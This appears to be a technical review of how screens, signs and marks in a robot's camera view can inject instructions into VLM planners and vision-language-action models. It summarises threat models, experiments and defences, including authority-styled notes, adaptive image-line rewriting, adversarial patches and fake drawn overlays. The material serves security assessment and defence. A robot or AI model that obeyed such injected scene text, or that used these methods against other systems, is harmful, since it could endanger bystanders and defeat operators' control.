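# Screens in a robot's view as a source of injected instructions: threat models, tests and defences

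## How camera images become robot actions, and what prompt injection is

Many robots now choose their actions using AI models that take in both camera images and text, and these models can read words that appear in the images. Suppose a delivery robot crossing an office lobby passes a wall screen that tells robots to stop, or to take their parcels to another door. The sentence becomes part of the robot's camera image, although the company that runs the robot gave no such order. Whether the robot follows the instruction depends on how its software handles text in images.

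Security researchers treat this as a case of prompt injection, a term that comes from work on chatbots. A display here means any surface whose picture somebody can change electronically, such as the lobby screen, a phone, a television, a digital sign or a screen on the side of a vehicle. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on robots that run on large AI models, groups displays with printed signs, labels and QR codes as entry points. In all of these cases the camera can work perfectly, and the fault is that the model gives too much authority to what it reads.

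### The control loop

A robot of this kind works in a loop. The camera takes a picture, the software turns that picture and a standing instruction into a movement, the robot moves, and the next picture shows a slightly different scene. In symbols:

a_t = π(l, o_t)

Here π is the policy, the function that turns observations and a task instruction into robot actions. The operator's instruction is l (for example, to take a parcel to the fourth-floor reception), and t counts the steps of the loop. At step t, o_t is the camera image and a_t is the action, such as a pair of wheel speeds. Many systems also give the policy the robot's measurements of its own body, such as joint angles.

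Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, use notation that includes the instruction in the observation, while *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) keeps the two separate. Separating them suits a security question better because different people control them. The operator writes the instruction, l, but the observation, o_t, contains whatever is in front of the camera, so anyone who can change a display in the robot's view can change part of it.

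The lobby screen's sentence arrives inside o_t, so securing the channel that carries l would not keep it out. The policy computes one output from both inputs, and nothing in the formula prevents a change in o_t from altering a_t just as a new instruction would.

A robot model can end up taking its task largely from what the camera shows, whatever its designers intended. *LangForce* (2026) reports one measurement of this, made in simulation with no attacker involved. A model that received both images and instructions succeeded in 47.8% of attempts across 24 benchmark tasks, while a version that received only images succeeded in 44.6%. The training scenes closely resembled the test scenes, so the model could mostly guess its task from the image. A more varied test might well widen the gap between the two versions.

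Kadam and Parsa report that most recent policies for robot arms predict an "action chunk", a short run of future actions computed from one observation, whereas most navigation policies still predict one step at a time. When a policy works in chunks, a single frame that includes the display can affect several movements before the model processes another image. Most of these models also keep no memory of earlier images, so the screen's text is no longer in the input once the screen is out of view. But the robot may by then be somewhere it would not otherwise have gone, and its next image is taken from there. Liu and colleagues describe the same feedback, in which a small error at one step changes the next observation and can grow over a long task.

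### Planners and direct controllers

A vision-language model, or VLM, takes images and text and produces text. A VLM planner is a VLM that writes a plan or chooses the next step, which other software then carries out. The policy therefore splits in two:

z_t = π_high(l, o_t)

a_t = π_low(z_t, o_t)

The planner is π_high, and its output, z_t, might be a phrase such as "go to the lift". The lower part, π_low, turns that phrase into motion. This simplifies Kadam and Parsa's factorisation, in which the planner may also receive earlier images. It matters for risk assessment that π_low never receives the original instruction, l. If text on a screen causes the planner to output "wait by the door", the software that drives the wheels receives only that phrase and cannot compare it with the original instruction.

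Google DeepMind released a current example in July 2026. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a VLM, Gemini Robotics ER 2, that observes the room, works out the steps of a task and tracks progress, while a separate model produces the movements. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) adds that developers stream video, audio or text into the planner and register navigation software or a motor-control model as tools for it to call. It also lists digital displays among the instruments that the planner can read. A robot may need to read a thermostat or a floor indicator, so telling it to ignore every screen is not a general solution.

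A vision-language-action model, or VLA, maps camera images and a text instruction directly to motor actions. The term dates from RT-2, a 2023 model that wrote robot actions as text tokens, the small units that language models process. *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* describes three components of a typical VLA. A visual encoder turns the image into tokens, a backbone taken from a vision-language model (VLM) processes them together with the instruction's tokens, and an action head converts the result into motor commands. If a screen is in view, the backbone therefore processes whatever the encoder has captured of its text alongside the operator's instruction.

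The practical difference is that a planner produces a written plan that a person or program can inspect before the robot moves, while a VLA may expose nothing between the image and the motor command.

Product labels do not always show which design a robot uses, so an assessor has to ask what the model outputs. Kadam and Parsa count layered systems as VLAs, and some single-network VLAs write out a subtask before they act. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) uses a narrower definition that excludes any model that only picks from a set of ready-made skills.

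### Direct and indirect prompt injection

A prompt is the text that tells a language model what to do. Prompt injection means making a model follow instructions that its operator or user did not give. NIST (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection by who the attacker is. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the system's main user, who enters text meant to override the application developer's more trusted instructions. For a robot, the attacker would be someone with access to the normal command channel who words a request to get around the operator's rules.

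In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material that the model reads while it works. The attacker needs no direct access to the system, and the victim is often the user. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) first described this attack in full in *Not what you've signed up for*. They studied chatbots and other applications that fetch web pages, emails or documents and pass them to a language model. In one demonstration, a chatbot in a browser sidebar followed instructions hidden in the page the user had open. Greshake and colleagues compared processing such text to running code from an untrusted source. They also showed with an example that instructions could be hidden in images once models accepted images as input.

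NIST attributes the weakness to the design of language models, which do not receive data and instructions in separate channels. It likens this to SQL injection, a decades-old flaw in which a database executes text that someone typed into a form. In a robot, l and o_t start out separate but do not stay that way, and the separation protects nothing unless the model has also learned that only l may set the task. Robots therefore share this weakness with chatbots, although the comparison has its limits.

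An attack is a physical prompt injection when the planted material sits in front of a camera. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) call it "physical in delivery but linguistic in mechanism" in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*. The attacker only needs to place words the model can read in the camera's view, and doesn't need access to the robot's software or network.

*Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots*, a UC Santa Cruz announcement from early 2026, describes the problem for a general audience. It introduces a study called CHAI, short for command hijacking against embodied AI, meaning AI that runs a physical machine. The idea came from Maciej Buszko, a graduate student in a security course taught by the computer scientist Alvaro Cardenas. The announcement gives the example of a self-driving car, which, if it can respond to the words on a street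 sign, can also respond to words that somebody else has put up. It calls this "environmental indirect prompt injection", also known as physical prompt injection. The announcement presents CHAI as the first academic exploration of such attacks on embodied AI, but that may be disputable, since Liu and colleagues list it beside several other papers on text in a robot's surroundings.

### Words, computed patterns and false pictures

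A screen can change a robot's behaviour by showing readable text, a computed pattern, or a false picture of an object. Only readable text is prompt injection in the strict sense.

A typographic attack is text placed in an image to change what a vision model reports or decides. Samarakoon and colleagues cite 2021 work by Goh and colleagues on CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions, in which words laid over an image overrode the model's classification of it. A wrong name on a box is a simple example, because it gives false information about the box. A typographic attack is also a prompt injection when the text gives the model an instruction to obey, such as a sentence ordering robots to leave the building.

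An adversarial patch is an image region, usually without readable meaning, that an attacker has computed to change a model's output. The attacker adjusts the pixels step by step, checking each time whether the output has moved closer to the desired one. Brown and colleagues described such patches in 2017 as a way to fool image classifiers, years before anyone used a VLM to control a robot.

Liu and colleagues separate patches from readable signs because the two need different defences. To resist a sign, the robot has to track where the words came from and what they are allowed to change, while resisting a patch requires perception that is robust to small, deliberate disturbances. In their account, a patch corrupts the raw observation and a sign leaves it intact. That distinction seems less clear for displays than the survey suggests, because a camera records a pattern on a screen as accurately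 as it records a sentence. The two attacks differ in how the model goes wrong after the image is recorded.

A screen can mislead a robot with a false picture that contains neither an order nor a computed disturbance. The lobby screen might show a life-size person standing in the robot's path, or an open corridor where there is a wall. A robot that stops for the person is following its instruction and safety rules correctly, but acting on false information about the room. Liu and colleagues make this distinction for a related case, in which an attacker forges the robot's stored record of where things are. The planner can follow the user's instruction and still produce the wrong plan. They add that forged facts may look more innocent than an explicit command, so a filter that searches for suspicious wording could miss them.

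Let o_t be the image with the screen switched off and o′_t the image with the attacker's content on it. Text, a pattern or a false picture can each make π(l, o′_t) differ from π(l, o_t) while l stays the same. A difference alone does not prove an attack, because a robot that reads the floor number in a lift should behave differently when the number changes. The problem begins when scene content acts as the instruction in place of l. Instruction-like input is the broad name for words, arrows, filmed demonstrations or computed images that change what the robot does as a command would.

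### The parts of a threat model

A threat model is a six-part written account of what could go wrong because of an attacker, precise enough for someone else to check.

| Part | Question | Lobby example |
|---|---|---|
| Asset | What needs protection? | The parcel, the people in the lobby, the delivery service |
| Attacker | Who might interfere? | A person who can change the picture on the lobby screen |
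| Capability | What can that person do, and what do they know? | Can show any image; knows the robot's make but not its software |
| Route | How does the content reach the motors? | Screen, camera image, planner, navigation software |
| Harm | What happens in the world? | The robot blocks an exit or hands the parcel to a stranger |
| Assumptions | What does the analysis take for granted? | The attacker cannot alter the robot's software or the operator's instruction |

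NIST has standard terms for several of these entries. It calls the ability to modify what a model reads "resource control", which every indirect prompt injection relies on. It grades an attacker's knowledge as white-box (full knowledge of the model and its weights), grey-box (partial knowledge) or black-box (little or none). It also classifies attacks by the attacker's aim. Using a screen to halt the robot is an attack on availability, using it to send the robot to the wrong door is an attack on integrity, and using it to make the robot disclose what it has seen or been told is an attack on privacy.

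Liu and colleagues describe an attack's route by recording where the attacker first gains influence, by what technique, which later components the influence passes through, and what it finally causes. They warn against classifying an attack by its last step. A robot may hit a glass door because of a written order, a computed adversarial patch, a false picture of an open corridor or poor perception in low light, and each cause needs a different fix. Poor perception is a safety failure with no attacker. A display can also cause that kind of failure, for instance when a building manager posts a notice meant for another company's cleaning robots. A threat model built only around attackers would leave out the notice, even though the robot receives the same sort of image as it would in an attack.

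Assumptions are the easiest part to leave out. The lobby example assumes that whoever controls the screen cannot also reach l. If the screen and the robot's command server share the building's network, that assumption needs checking before anyone relies on the rest of the table.

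## Finding where a screen's content can act as an instruction

The route depends on the robot's design more than any other part of the threat model does, because different robots process the same sentence on the lobby screen with different software. Text recognition software may copy the sentence into a language model's input. A VLM planner may read it directly from the camera image, while a VLA may turn the whole image into motion without producing any text. Some newer policies also accept arrows, boxes or recorded demonstrations as instructions, so a screen would not need to show any words. One robot can combine several of these designs.

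A screen's content can act as an instruction only if the robot's software picks it up and lets it change the task. When a robot ignores a message, an assessor should find out whether it failed to read the text or read it and rejected it, because a robot that could not make out a small sign may still obey a large one.

### Text recognition and scene descriptions

In some robots, the language model that does the planning never receives the image. Other software examines each camera picture and passes on a written account of it:

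s_t = D(o_t)

z_t = LM(l, s_t)

The describing software, D, produces a written account, s_t. The language model, LM, combines s_t with the operator's instruction, l, to produce the next step of the plan, z_t. Trusted and untrusted content mix in the model's context, the single text input that contains both l and s_t.

How much of a screen's content reaches the context depends on D. Optical character recognition (OCR) converts text in an image into characters, so it could copy the lobby screen's sentence into the context word for word. An image-captioning model might repeat the sentence, summarise it or mention only that there is a screen on the wall. An object detector that returns names from a fixed list can pass on a false name but not an instruction.

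When a robot uses OCR to pass on-screen text to its language model, the model processes a stranger's text alongside its user's, as did the chatbots that Greshake and colleagues attacked through web pages. This similarity is a good reason to assume that on-screen text can act as an instruction, although it is not evidence from a robot experiment.

Experimental evidence on false names comes from a simulated home. In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) told a robot to find an object, pick it up and carry it to a set place. They put stickers with the object's name on tables, chairs and floors. The robot's software cropped the image around each thing it detected, and CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions, compared each crop with the name. If the match was close enough, CLIP's label replaced the one from the robot's ordinary object detector. The software then wrote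 the label into a 3D map of the home, which the planner consulted at every later step.

The false label stayed in the map after the sticker left the camera's view, and the robot often fetched the wrong object. Iranmanesh and Liu compare this to cache poisoning, in which one false entry in a computer's stored data misleads every program that reads it later. A screen would presumably need to show the word only until the robot stored the label.

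This experiment tests only part of the route. The planner was a fixed program with no language model, and the stickers named an object but gave no orders. Iranmanesh and Liu also had to add the weak component themselves. The standard version of HomeRobot, their robot software, takes its labels from a detector called DETIC, which they say does not respond to written words, so the same stickers would have had no effect on it. They argue that their modified version resembles other robots that use CLIP. Replacing one perception component can therefore open or close the route, even if the rest of the robot stays the same.

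### Planners that read the image

A VLM planner needs no separate text recognition, because the model receives the image itself. In the experiment by Samarakoon and colleagues, the operator's words and a stranger's reached the model in the same request. Each request stated that the model controlled a robot arm, gave the task and included an overhead photograph of a table with fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets, with a printed note just below the baskets. The model had to name an item and a basket, list the steps and briefly explain its decision.

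The model therefore received the operator's command as text and the note as part of the image, both in one request. The request included instructions to analyse the image and decide what the robot should do, but none on how to treat writing in the image.

The notes redirected all three models in some trials, and the model's explanation mentioned the note in 99.9% of the successful attacks. This is strong evidence that the models had read the notes, but weaker evidence about why they chose a particular basket, because the answer format put the explanation after the item and the basket. Samarakoon and colleagues also sorted the explanations by keyword search, which could misclassify some of them.

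The models also resisted in different ways. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to mention the note and reject it, whereas GPT-4o tended not to mention it, which Samarakoon and colleagues interpret as inattention. If they are right, GPT-4o's resistance might weaken with larger or better-placed text. Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) point out in *Reading Between the Pixels* that hostile text reaches VLMs at many font sizes and under many visual conditions. They also found that robustness patterns differ between models, so testing one planner provides little evidence about a robot that uses another.

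The evidence for this route covers only written plans, because Samarakoon and colleagues used still photographs and no robot carried out the answers. They also showed the text on paper, and a lit screen may be easier or harder to read. Even so, an assessor working with a planner that can read displays, such as Gemini Robotics ER 2, should assume that it will read the text, and should concentrate on whether the text can change the task.

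### Models that turn images into motion

In a VLA, trusted and untrusted content mix inside the network, so text on a screen could affect a movement without appearing as text in a log. This can happen only if the model still recognises written words, which is uncertain.

VLAs are built on VLMs, many of which can read, but training on robot data can weaken the abilities a VLA inherits. In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested one such ability, finding a named object in an image. They moved a wine bottle and measured which part of the image the model linked to the bottle's name. In PaliGemma, the VLM underlying three of their robot models, the link moved with the bottle. Only one of those three, π0.5, showed a similar shift. Reading is a different skill, but the result is a reason not to assume that a VLA can read just because its underlying VLM can.

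Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulation Facing Threats*, added text to the simulated camera images of two VLAs, LLaRA and OpenVLA. Without added text or other attacks, LLaRA failed in 14.0% of attempts across 14 tasks. Adding text changed its failure rate on any one task by at most 20 percentage points, in either direction. On the task with the largest changes, the failure rate rose from 55% to 75% with one text and fell to 35% with another. Blurring the image raised the average failure rate much more, to 60.8%. Adversarial patches computed with full knowledge of the model raised the failure rate by at least 45 points on every task.

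Cheng and colleagues conclude that the effect of text depends on the model and on what the text means. LLaRA's mixed results look more like disturbance or chance than obedience. However, the test counted failed tasks, so it could not show whether the arm followed the text's instructions. Both models are from 2024, and newer VLAs may behave differently.

### Whether these models follow the scene or the instruction

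Several studies from 2026 provide indirect evidence by testing how closely a VLA follows its operator's instructions. If a VLA largely ignores the words in its instruction channel, it seems unlikely to follow words in a small patch of a camera image.

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, kept each scene fixed and changed the instruction to name another object that the robot could see and reach. They tested two VLAs and two world-action models, a related design that also learns to predict future images. In simulation, the arm went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials, depending on the model, and for the newly named object in 0.5% to 13.0%. Results were similar on real robots, where π0.5 went for the original object in 80.8% of trials and the new one in 10.8%. For GR00T N1.7, the other VLA, the figures were 94.2% and 4.2%.

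The instruction still had some influence. Jiang and colleagues could recover which object the new instruction named from the models' internal activity, although this information did not decide the action. When they replaced the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence, π0.5's success rate fell from 98.2% to 64.9% on a set of tasks where each scene suggests its own target, and from 98.0% to 11.7% on a set where many tasks share a scene and only the instruction distinguishes them. A policy may therefore depend heavily on language in a room where several tasks are possible, and a lobby or a kitchen may be closer to that case.

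Zhang and colleagues recorded where the gripper first closed and found two kinds of shortcut among six VLAs. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA still went to the place where the scene's usual task began. The three π models responded to the new instruction, but mostly went to where the named object had stood during training, regardless of its current position. In a separate test, the researchers kept the instruction the same and swapped the positions of the requested object and another object. π0.5 reached the requested object at its new position in only 42 of 200 attempts, and the other five models almost always went to its old position.

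The two papers' results for π0.5 seem to conflict, since Jiang and colleagues found that it usually kept to the original object. They recorded which object the arm approached, whereas Zhang and colleagues recorded where it went. If the original object is where the newly named one was in training, the same movement could produce both results. That may explain some of the difference, but it is only a guess.

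Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) ran the reverse experiment in *LA4VLA*, keeping the instruction fixed and changing the image. They trained a small VLA on short movements such as lowering an object or carrying it to the left. With the matching image, the predicted movement went in the commanded direction in 98% of 100 cases. This fell to 63% with no image and to 35% with an image from a movement in the opposite direction. Random choice would give 50%, so the opposite image had pulled the movement away from the command.

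This is the most worrying of these results for someone assessing a display, because it suggests that a familiar-looking picture could redirect a VLA even if a written order could not. However, Lin and colleagues replaced the entire image, and a screen usually fills only part of the view. It is not known how much of the view a screen would have to fill to have this effect.

*Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested instructions about how to do a task, such as which end of a carrot to grasp. The study collected failed attempts by five VLAs and had another model write a correction for each. It reran each attempt with the correction, with a version that reversed its advice, or with no added advice and a new random seed. Across the three general-purpose VLAs, 12.8% of the failures became successes with the correction, 11.8% with the reversed advice and 28.2%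 with only a new seed. The other two VLAs, which were designed to follow instructions better, also did best with only a new seed.

This matters for robots in which a VLM planner directs a VLA. Park and colleagues tested this setup with the planner adding a new instruction at every check. Average success fell by 12.9 percentage points for the general-purpose models and by 17.0 for the other two. If a screen corrupted the planner's output in such a robot, the VLA might fail at its task instead of carrying out the attacker's. But a controller trained on a fixed set of planner commands does follow those commands, and would probably follow an injected one too.

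The diagnostics suggest that many current VLAs are unlikely to obey a written sign, but that may change. When Park and colleagues retrained models on instructions that described each part of a movement, the models moved in the direction that a correction specified in about 84% of attempts, up from about 53%. The corrections still came through the operator's channel, so this is not evidence that the models would obey a screen. But the study shows that developers are working to strengthen the response to language, so an assessor should repeat any test of scene text after the developer retrains the model.

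### Policies trained to follow marks and demonstrations

It is hard to single out one of eight identical bottles in words, so some researchers have trained robots to take instructions as drawings or demonstrations. These systems raise a different concern because they are trained to let certain visible marks determine what the arm does.

The designs differ in how the mark reaches the robot. In *Robotic Visual Instruction* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2025), a user draws over the robot's first camera image on a tablet or computer. A circle shows where to grip an object, an arrow shows where it should go, and colours give the order of the steps. A VLM turns the sketch into a plan and program code. A separate detector, trained on about 2,000 images, finds the start, bends and end of each arrow, and the system uses depth data to convert those points into positions in the room.

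Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Point What You Mean*, let an operator draw a box around the target on the first overhead image. Their policy, Point-VLA, receives that marked image as a separate input alongside the live camera images for the rest of the task. In *VP-VLA*, a planner draws the marks without a person's help. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VP-VLA*, use a VLM to choose the object and destination, then overlay a crosshair on one and a box around the other. The controller receives both the marked image, m_t, and the original one:

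a_t = π(l, o_t, m_t)

The training also makes the model report the coordinates of each mark, so that it treats marks as guidance and not as visual noise.

Wu, Kumar and Berenson (2026), in *Topology-Informed Visual Prompting For Vision Language Action Policies*, draw directly on the live camera image. Their robots handle tasks where the arm must go around an obstacle first, such as the post of a rack. A VLM predicts the path, and software draws it on the image as an arrow before the policy chooses its next movements:

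õ_t = R(o_t, w_t)

a_t = π(l, õ_t)

Here w_t is the predicted path, R is the drawing software and õ_t is the image with the arrow on it. The policy has no separate channel for the arrow.

These marks all normally come from a trusted source, either the operator's tablet or the robot's own software, but a screen in the room could show a similar mark. In the design by Wu and colleagues, an arrow drawn by the software and one recorded by the camera would both reach the policy as coloured pixels in the same image. If the policy cannot tell them apart by appearance, nothing else in its input identifies their source. The training images either had overlaid arrows or had none, so the policy apparently had no examples of an arrow that it should ignore.

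The trick may not work easily, because a mark on a screen has a frame around it and may suffer from glare or a slanted view, whereas an overlay is always clean. That difference may not be enough protection, because developers train on varied images. Li and colleagues varied the paths, drawing styles and line thickness in their training images to cope with untidy sketches, and the same tolerance might help an imitation succeed.

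A stronger objection is that these systems take a mark's meaning from where it lies in the image, so a crosshair on a wall screen marks a point on that screen and would not direct the arm to a cup on the table. An attacker would have more choice of targets with a display that lies behind or beneath the objects in the camera's view, such as a screen built into a tabletop. A long arrow might also suggest a direction of travel without touching any object.

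Separate inputs should also help, though less than they seem to. In VP-VLA, a real crosshair appears only in the marked image, while one on a screen would appear in both the marked and the original image. Software could compare the two images and detect the fake crosshair, but the policy may not have learned to do this. In Point-VLA, a box on a screen could enter the first image before the operator draws anything, and would then stay in the policy's input for the whole task.

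Point-VLA also has a mode in which the instruction comes from the scene. A model detects which object a person is pointing at, draws a box around it and combines the box with the person's spoken command. The same camera captures the operator's gesture and anything on a nearby screen. The system might therefore treat a video of someone pointing as a real gesture unless it checks who is in the room, although the attacker would still need a spoken command to go with it.

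Demonstrations seem harder to imitate on a screen. *What Enables In-Context Behavior Prompting for Manipulation?* (Patel, Pekarek and colleagues, 2026) presents the Behavior Prompting Policy, which receives a recorded demonstration as its prompt. A person makes the recording with a handheld device that captures movements as well as images. The policy follows the recording step by step, as a series of small goals. Removing the movement data made the policy worse at adapting its fine movements. A film on a screen would lack the movement data, and the policy would receive it through the live camera, not as the prompt.

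No published experiment appears to have shown one of these policies such a mark or film on a physical screen, so the claim that a policy could mistake it for a genuine instruction is an untested inference. Such a mistake is most plausible where the overlay and the scene share one image, as in the design by Wu and colleagues, and least plausible for recorded demonstrations.

### What to ask the developer

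The developer's answers should cover the exact version of the software that the robot will run.

| Architecture | Possible route | Evidence so far | Questions for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OCR or captioning software with a language model | Scene text enters the model's context | Inferred from attacks on chatbots | Does recognised text enter the context word for word? Does the context show which words came from the camera? |
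| Object labels stored in a map | A word becomes a false label | Stickers in simulation, on modified software (Iranmanesh and Liu) | Does the labelling model respond to written words? How long does a label last, and what can correct it? |
| VLM planner | The planner reads the screen in the image | Printed notes in still photographs (Samarakoon and colleagues) | What do the planner's instructions say about text in images? At what size and distance can it read a screen? |
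| VLM planner directing a VLA or a set of skills | An injected plan step reaches the controller | Indirect, from tests of added instructions (Park and colleagues) | Does the controller accept free text or only fixed commands? What compares each step with the operator's instruction? |
| Single VLA | The picture changes the movement directly | Small, mixed effects from text in simulation (Cheng and colleagues); a strong effect from replacing the whole image (Lin and colleagues) | Does the robot follow a changed instruction in an unchanged scene? Who tested scene text on this version, and how? |
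| Policy trained on drawn marks | A mark on a screen resembles an overlay | Untested inference | Does the policy receive the original image, the marked image or both? Did training include marks that it should ignore? |
| Policy guided by gestures or demonstrations | A film resembles a person's instruction | Untested inference | Does the instruction come from the live camera or from a recording that the operator selects? How does the system check who gave it? |

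## How far the comparison with prompt injection in language models holds

Researchers have tested prompt injection far more on chatbots and software agents than on robots, so anyone assessing a screen in a robot's view has to rely partly on evidence from those systems. That evidence applies fairly well to a VLM planner that reads text, and less well to a VLA. It leaves out most of what matters when a screen misinforms a robot without giving it an order.

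### The case for the comparison

A language model receives the user's request and a fetched web page in one context, just as a robot's planner receives an operator's command and the text on a screen. Software therefore tags each part with its source. The tags are meant to make the model obey the user and treat the web page only as information.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models keep track of these tags. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different tags and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from a model's internal activity which tag a passage had. Because the words were the same each time, the probe could learn only the effect of the tags. They then ran the probe on real user messages wrapped in the tag for tool output, which is the tag a fetched web page would carry. Across four models, the probe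 still rated these messages as 76% to 88% likely to be user text, so the wording influenced the rating more than the tag did.

Simply stating that text came from the user could have a similar effect. Ye and colleagues wrote 212 framings for the same command to upload a secret file, some of which made this claim, and hid them in web pages that an agent was summarising. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed 2% of the time when the probe rated the command least like user text, and 70% of the time when it rated the command most like user text.

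If a robot's planner works the same way, it could treat a sentence on a lobby screen that sounds like an operator's order as a real one, even if the software labels the image as camera input. This is an inference, because the study used only text and models of moderate size.

NIST likens prompt injection to SQL injection, but David C considers the comparison dangerous in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Developers can properly fix SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never runs the data. A language model only predicts the next token and has no such separation to enforce. David C therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that outsiders may always be able to trick into misusing its privileges. On this view,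 designers should assume that some injections will succeed and limit what the system can then do. For a robot, that would mean limits on movement that apply regardless of the planner's output.

### Authority claims and warnings

Results from Samarakoon and colleagues, who showed printed notes to three VLM planners, fit this account. Notes made to look like messages from the system, the operator or a safety authority redirected GPT-4o in 57% to 80% of trials, depending on how the operator had phrased the task, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 63% to 80%. Qwen3-VL-32B followed them in only 6% to 13%. Notes that looked like ordinary workplace labels never redirected any of the three. Role confusion would predict this, but the labels were also vaguer than the other notes, which may explain part of the difference.

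Warnings help some models more than others. Adding a standing instruction to ignore any instructions written in the scene cut the attack success rate across all 20 notes from 29.4% to 0.3% on Gemini and from 27.0% to 6.7% on GPT-4o. GPT-4o still followed two of the notes in every trial in which the operator's command spelled out the sorting rule. These figures probably overstate the warning's effectiveness, because nobody had rewritten the notes to get around it.

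### Attackers who adapt

Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Repeat-After-Me*, measured what an attacker gains by rewriting. They tested six VLMs, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on scanned documents rather than robots. In each of 100 tasks, a user asked an ordinary question about a document, and the attacker could only add one line of text at the top of the document's image. The attacker could see the model's replies but not its internal workings. In the harder of two tests, an attack counted as successful only if the model called a software tool the user had not asked for, with exactly the name and settings the attacker had chosen.

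Earlier attacks of this kind described a new task and tried to make the model do it instead of the user's task. *Repeat-After-Me* instead uses a line that supplies the opening of the reply the attacker wants, which the model can produce without abandoning the user's question. One language model rewrites the line and another scores the target's response, for up to 50 rounds of 32 candidates each.

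The attack succeeded in 47% of tasks on both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, in 85% on Gemini 3.1 Pro and in 85% to 100% on the three open-weight models. Instructions written into the image in plain language succeeded at most 18% of the time on the commercial models. The rewriting mattered most on the models that were hardest to attack, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, where the best prepared lines succeeded only 6% of the time without it. A test with a fixed list of signs would have made both models look much safer than they were.

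Chen and colleagues also applied several simple defences to the finished images. The table gives the attack success rate on the tool-calling test.

| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Warning to treat text in images as data | 36% | 11% | 14% |
| Warning to call tools only when the user asks | 46% | 8% | 18% |
| OCR text added, with suspected injections removed | 38% | 19% | 46% |
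| The same, with a warning about the image | 32% | 3% | 16% |
| Full OCR text added and marked as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |
| Image shrunk and enlarged again | 4% | 25% | 57% |

No defence worked well on all three models. The OCR defences still gave the VLM the original image, so an injection removed from the extracted text remained in the picture. Marking the injected line as untrusted in the extracted text worked better than removing it without a warning, perhaps because the model then had an explicit label for that line. All of these figures are for an attacker who did not know about the defence, and one who tuned the image against it would presumably do better.

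In a simulated chat assistant with strong written protections, a text-only attack never succeeded on GPT-5.5, but text combined with a tuned image succeeded in 90% of attempts. A developer's good results against injected text are therefore weak evidence that its system resists attacks that use images. Chen and colleagues also placed every image in the user's part of the conversation, and they expect the attack to be weaker if the image arrives as tool output. An assessor could usefully ask which of the two a robot uses, although the findings on tags suggest that the label alone may not protect it much.

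### From a model's reply to a physical effect

A document image reaches the model as a clean file, whereas a robot sees a screen through a lens, from a distance and often at an angle. Chen and colleagues found large differences between models even with clean files. With lettering 8 pixels high, the attack success rate fell to 5% on GPT-5.5 and 7% on Claude Opus 4.7 but stayed at 76% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. At the lowest contrast, it fell to zero on the first two models but stayed at 77% on Gemini. Distance or glare might therefore protect one robot but do little for another that uses a different model as its planner.

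The model's reply also does no harm until something carries it out. In *AgentHijack*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how many attacks still work after that step in computer-use agents, which are programs that operate a computer by looking at screenshots. The attack was an adversarial patch on a web page, with no written command. The researchers optimised a patch for each of five models, with full access to the model, then gave the agent a harmless task that took it to the page. They combined 15 attacker goals, such as copying a private key or stopping a service, with two kinds of page and four versions of the harmless task, giving 120 cases for each model and 600 in total.

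The model produced the attacker's target text in 84.5% of cases. The agent's software recognised the output as the intended action in 47.0% of cases, and the computer ended up in the state the attacker wanted in 20.3%. After some successful attacks the agent returned to the user's task, so completing the task did not show that the attack had failed.

The models varied widely around this average. UI-TARS-1.5-7B produced the target text every time, but no attack on it reached the final stage. Qwen3.5-4B produced the text in 89.2% of cases, and 55.8% of attacks on it took full effect. Ranking the two models' vulnerability by their output alone would therefore put them in the wrong order. Robot studies that score only a written plan could mislead in the same way. However, the agent's software may not account for all of the first drop, because Liu, Sun and colleagues describe the text measure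 as offline, and the live pages also changed how the patch looked.

The patches were also sensitive to position. In a separate check, a patch produced the target text in 11 of 12 trials at its trained position and in none of 96 trials at eight other positions. A robot's view shifts as it moves, so a patch made this way would be unlikely to work on a robot unless the attacker had also trained the patch for movement.

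Attacks on robots can also cause physical harm. Liu, Sun and colleagues ran their attacks on virtual machines that they could restore afterwards, but an injury from a robot arm cannot be reversed that way. Samarakoon and colleagues give the example of a note on a coffee cup that would make an arm extend fully beside someone. A software agent can usually wait for approval before an irreversible action without causing much trouble, but a robot that waits in a fire exit or a traffic lane may cause harm.

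### Scene text that a robot should act on

Developers of software agents can at least state a simple rule: an agent may use text from a web page as information but must never follow it as an instruction. Robots need a more complicated rule because they should act on some of the signs they see. A delivery robot should slow down or change its route when it reads a wet-floor notice. A self-driving car should stop when a flagger, the worker who directs traffic at roadworks, holds up a stop sign, even though the passenger didn't ask it to stop.

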